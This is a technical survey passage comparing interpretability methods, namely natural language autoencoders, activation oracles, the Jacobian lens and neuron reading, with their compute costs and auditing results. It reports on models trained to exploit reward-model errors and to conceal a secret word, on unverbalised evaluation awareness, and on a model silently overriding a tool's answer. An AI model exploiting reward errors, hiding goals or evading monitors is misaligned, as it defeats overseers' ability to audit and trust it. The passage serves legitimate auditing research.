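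## Other ways to read internal states and what they cost

Before an auditor can use an SAE's latents, someone has to name them and test the names. Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens turn the same activations directly into words. Researchers at Goodfire argue that the model's own neurons are readable enough to make a second network unnecessary.

### Natural language autoencoders

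A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation into a readable code and reconstructs it, but the code is a short English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation x in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, reads z and produces x̂. It has only the layers up to the one where x came from. Training minimises the average of

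‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ = AR(z) and z is a sample from AV(x)

AV stands for activation verbaliser and AR for activation reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients do not pass through the words the verbaliser samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the open-model versions, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

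This objective doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even legible. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first fine-tune both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the verbaliser for moving away from the style it learned from those summaries. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this keeps the verbaliser from writing descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but a person can't understand. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse.

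The NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance after the summaries and 60 to 80% when finished. Many SAEs explain a similar share, but the figures are not directly comparable because the NLAs rescale every activation to length 1.

An SAE has to be wider to capture rarer concepts, such as individual London boroughs. An NLA doesn't have to grow to mention a borough, because it writes in English, which already has a name for each one. The compute it needs depends instead on the size of the language model.

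### What an NLA costs to train and run

Suppose someone trains an NLA for Llama-3.1 8B to read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, using 500,000 activations and eight 150-token explanations per activation. Writing the explanations and updating both copies would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 40 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. That is more compute than an SAE with 32,768 latents would take, but far less than one with a million. Training would take longer than 40 GPU-hours in practice, because GPUs generate text much less efficiently than they process it.

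Using the NLA is the most computationally demanding part. Generating a 150-token explanation takes about 150 times as much computation as running Llama on the token it explains. Explaining every token in a billion would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, compared with 11 minutes for the small SAE's encoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations typically run to hundreds of tokens per activation and that reading every token of a long transcript this way is impractical.

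Smaller readers might need less compute. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a compact model based on Qwen3-4B decoded activations from larger models better than verbalisers built from those larger models did. An NLA may also keep working after its model is updated. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models without retraining them, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also had the NLA describe the difference between two models' activations, which revealed the secret word that most of their fine-tuned models had learned to conceal.

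Access is a harder problem for outsiders, because building an NLA in the standard way requires the model's weights. Both parts of the NLA start as copies of the model. A company could give an auditor a trained SAE without sharing its model, but it couldn't do the same with a verbaliser, which is a modified copy of the model. For a closed model, the company would have to run the verbaliser and send the auditor its output, and the auditor would have to trust that nobody had altered the text.

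### The auditing game without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on the auditing game with the planted objective. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on text describing 52 invented errors in reward models. It had learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An agent won if it established that the model knew these behaviors exploited documented errors. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, using only generic text.

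When agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help, with or without the training data. It had latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model error.

This is the clearest advantage over SAEs in any of the auditing experiments, but the comparison was not quite even. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained traces of the documents about reward models, while the SAE's training data did not include them. In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data. The researchers interpret their result as the NLA drawing out information already in the target. That is useful to an auditor, but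 some of the explanation may come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activation it was given.

The result also depended on the set-up. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but never reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

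Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6 show how auditors might use the method. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the first Russian word appeared, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

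In the other case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph helped confirm this by showing that a sparse feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

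Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness in transcripts where Claude never mentioned being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the NLA's explanation of any token referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and Claude never mentioned a test in seven of those ten. Anthropic gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

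Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered the model away from it. More realistic prompts lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

The percentages are still hard to interpret, because any one of 50 tokens can flag a transcript, so small errors add up. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test on one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, Claude's responses mentioned being tested more often than the NLA's explanations did, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the part of the response where Claude mentioned it. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

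### Fluent explanations that are false

Many of the specific claims in NLA explanations are wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

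*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment reported on the Alignment Forum, shows that good reconstruction does not require true explanations. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Starting summaries | Explained variance after training | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims afterwards |
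|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful. One likely reason the false summaries allowed good reconstruction is that they usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and that token matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, explained 67% of the variance.

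Training did remove useless content. The researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. The verbaliser had a limited number of tokens, and a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the text can survive because the reconstructor can learn to use it.

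Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and its normal NLA's explanations were far less accurate than those of the NLA for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA was worse at reconstruction, explaining only 61% of the variance. An NLA's explained variance is therefore not good evidence that its explanations are true.

Anyone can catch the false claims above by comparing them with the text, but claims about what the model intends cannot be checked this way. SAE labels can be wrong too, but a latent is the same direction on every input, so a researcher can test its label on millions of tokens. An NLA produces a new explanation each time, so it is better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to providing evidence for an audit report.

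### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in December 2025. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly fine-tuned version of the model under study that receives the activation and the question in its prompt. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden system prompt or the tokens just before or after the activation.

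An oracle takes less computation to build and use than an NLA. At the same assumed speed, fine-tuning Llama on a million examples of 100 tokens would take about three GPU-hours. A question and answer totalling 50 tokens would take about 50 times as much computation as running the model on one token. Building an oracle requires the weights, and using one requires activations from the layers it was trained on.

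Oracles beat the SAE on the *AuditBench* model that was sceptical of AI regulation. But researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can answer, and auditors want to ask about hidden goals, where the correct answer is unknown. Auditors have to assume that what the oracle learned from questions with known answers carries over to questions about hidden goals.

An oracle can also take its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

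### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens reads an activation as a list of tokens. It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the matrix that normally produces the final token scores. The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the last layer, but directions often change from layer to layer.

A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each coordinate of an earlier state changes each coordinate of a later one. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives one linear map per layer, which translates that layer's activations into a form that can be read as tokens. Anthropic introduced this lens in its 2026 study of a "global workspace" in Claude, and used the study to argue that models represent concepts internally that never appear in their output.

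Some tokens have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a correction called the J++ lens. They group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group and learn a weight for each one, which mostly serves to discard the bad ones. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

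Fitting a lens requires gradients, but using it requires only activations and the matrices. If the later state is the final layer's, fitting takes 4,096 backward passes through Llama per passage, one for each coordinate. For 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, this takes about six GPU-hours and covers every layer at once. Reading one layer with the fitted lens adds about 7% to the computation of running Llama, nearly all of it to score the 128,256 possible tokens.

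The lens needs much less compute than an NLA, and it can't produce a false sentence because it outputs only a list of tokens. But such a list describes a concept poorly when no single word names it, such as code that passes its tests without solving the problem. Because the lens averages over many contexts, it can also misrepresent a token in an unusual context, and auditors are often interested in those contexts.

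### Goodfire's case for neurons

All these methods add something to the model to read it. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Chris Olah on the early research that popularised superposition, now thinks this may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition.

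The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the model stored the car feature this way so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements. Almost all the neurons in the last layer (99 to 100%) became easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had previously found almost none there that were. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of unrelated ones.

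Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He thinks much of the apparent disorder comes from neurons that extend an existing job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a meaning that looks unrelated unless one has watched the neuron develop. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

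Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or a clearly dominant one.

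AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a language model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Replacing strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

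These results are much better than those researchers reported in 2023, but each leaves room for doubt. Random text is as easy a test for neuron descriptions as for SAE labels. The 2.9% is an average, which could hide a large effect on rare inputs. The study's random-direction baselines therefore matter a great deal, because if arbitrary combinations of neurons were about as easy to describe, the results would reflect the new tools more than the neurons.

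testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks which texts the results rest on. The post proposes harder ones, including jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also asks whether a neuron's description reveals more about the model's behaviour than simply reading the prompt would, a test that SAE latents failed in the earlier prediction experiments. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it.

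### What would remain of the case for SAEs

If Goodfire is right, a second network is hardest to justify inside the MLPs. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' output directions, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. Reading neurons therefore leaves no reconstruction error, and the units do not change with a random seed or a choice of width. A reply to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, points out that researchers could trace circuits without training transcoders.

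The residual stream is different because it has no neurons of its own. Each layer of Llama-3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Reading the stream at a given point, including what attention has written there, still requires some way to separate those directions.

Describing the model's internal state also takes more neurons than SAE latents. If Llama could do without the same 92.2% of its activations, about 1,100 neurons per layer would remain on each token, compared with about 100 latents in a typical SAE. Across all 32 layers, that is about 36,000 neurons or 3,200 latents. The number of neurons is also fixed, whereas a researcher can train a wider SAE, or train one on specialized text, to separate concepts that the neurons combine.

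Evidence conflicts on whether SAEs merely rediscover neurons. According to Africa's summary of the essay, SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. But most of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled in Claude 3 Sonnet had no close match among the neurons in earlier layers. The difference might come from the models, the sites or how the researchers chose units. Running both comparisons on one modern model would help settle the question.

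Practical results don't depend on whether superposition is real. For example, inhibiting the latent for fake or suspicious content changed Claude's behaviour in tests. That finding would stand even if a few neurons could have done the same job, though the SAE would then have been unnecessary.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which did much of the early work on SAEs, has also changed its interpretability priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

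One reason is that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Both developments make it more important to read activations, but not necessarily with an SAE. Dictionaries suited the old aim particularly well because they were designed to list a model's components. For the new one, investigators have to weigh an SAE against probes, NLAs and the other methods in each investigation.

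The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1 8B, using the assumptions above. It gives the compute needed to read one token at one site, relative to running the model. The neuron row covers all layers, and its labelling cost uses the earlier GPT-4o mini price for repeated testing.

| Method | Access needed | Cost to build | Cost to read | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations from one site, in large numbers for training | 0.6 GPU-hours for 32,768 latents, 550 for a million | 1.7% to 51% | no latent for a rare concept, or a latent that misses some cases |
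| Probe | activations from one site and labelled examples | seconds, plus the cost of examples | almost nothing | detects an accidental pattern in the examples |
| Natural language autoencoder | weights to build, activations to use | 40 GPU-hours or more | 150 times or more | fluent but false details |
| Activation oracle | weights to build, activations to use | about 3 GPU-hours | about 50 times | a plausible answer suggested by the question |
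| Jacobian lens | gradients to build, activations to use | about 6 GPU-hours for all layers | 7% | misses concepts that have no single token |
| Neurons | activations inside every MLP | no training; about $2,800 to label 459,000 neurons | almost nothing | a description that covers the main job and omits a rare one |
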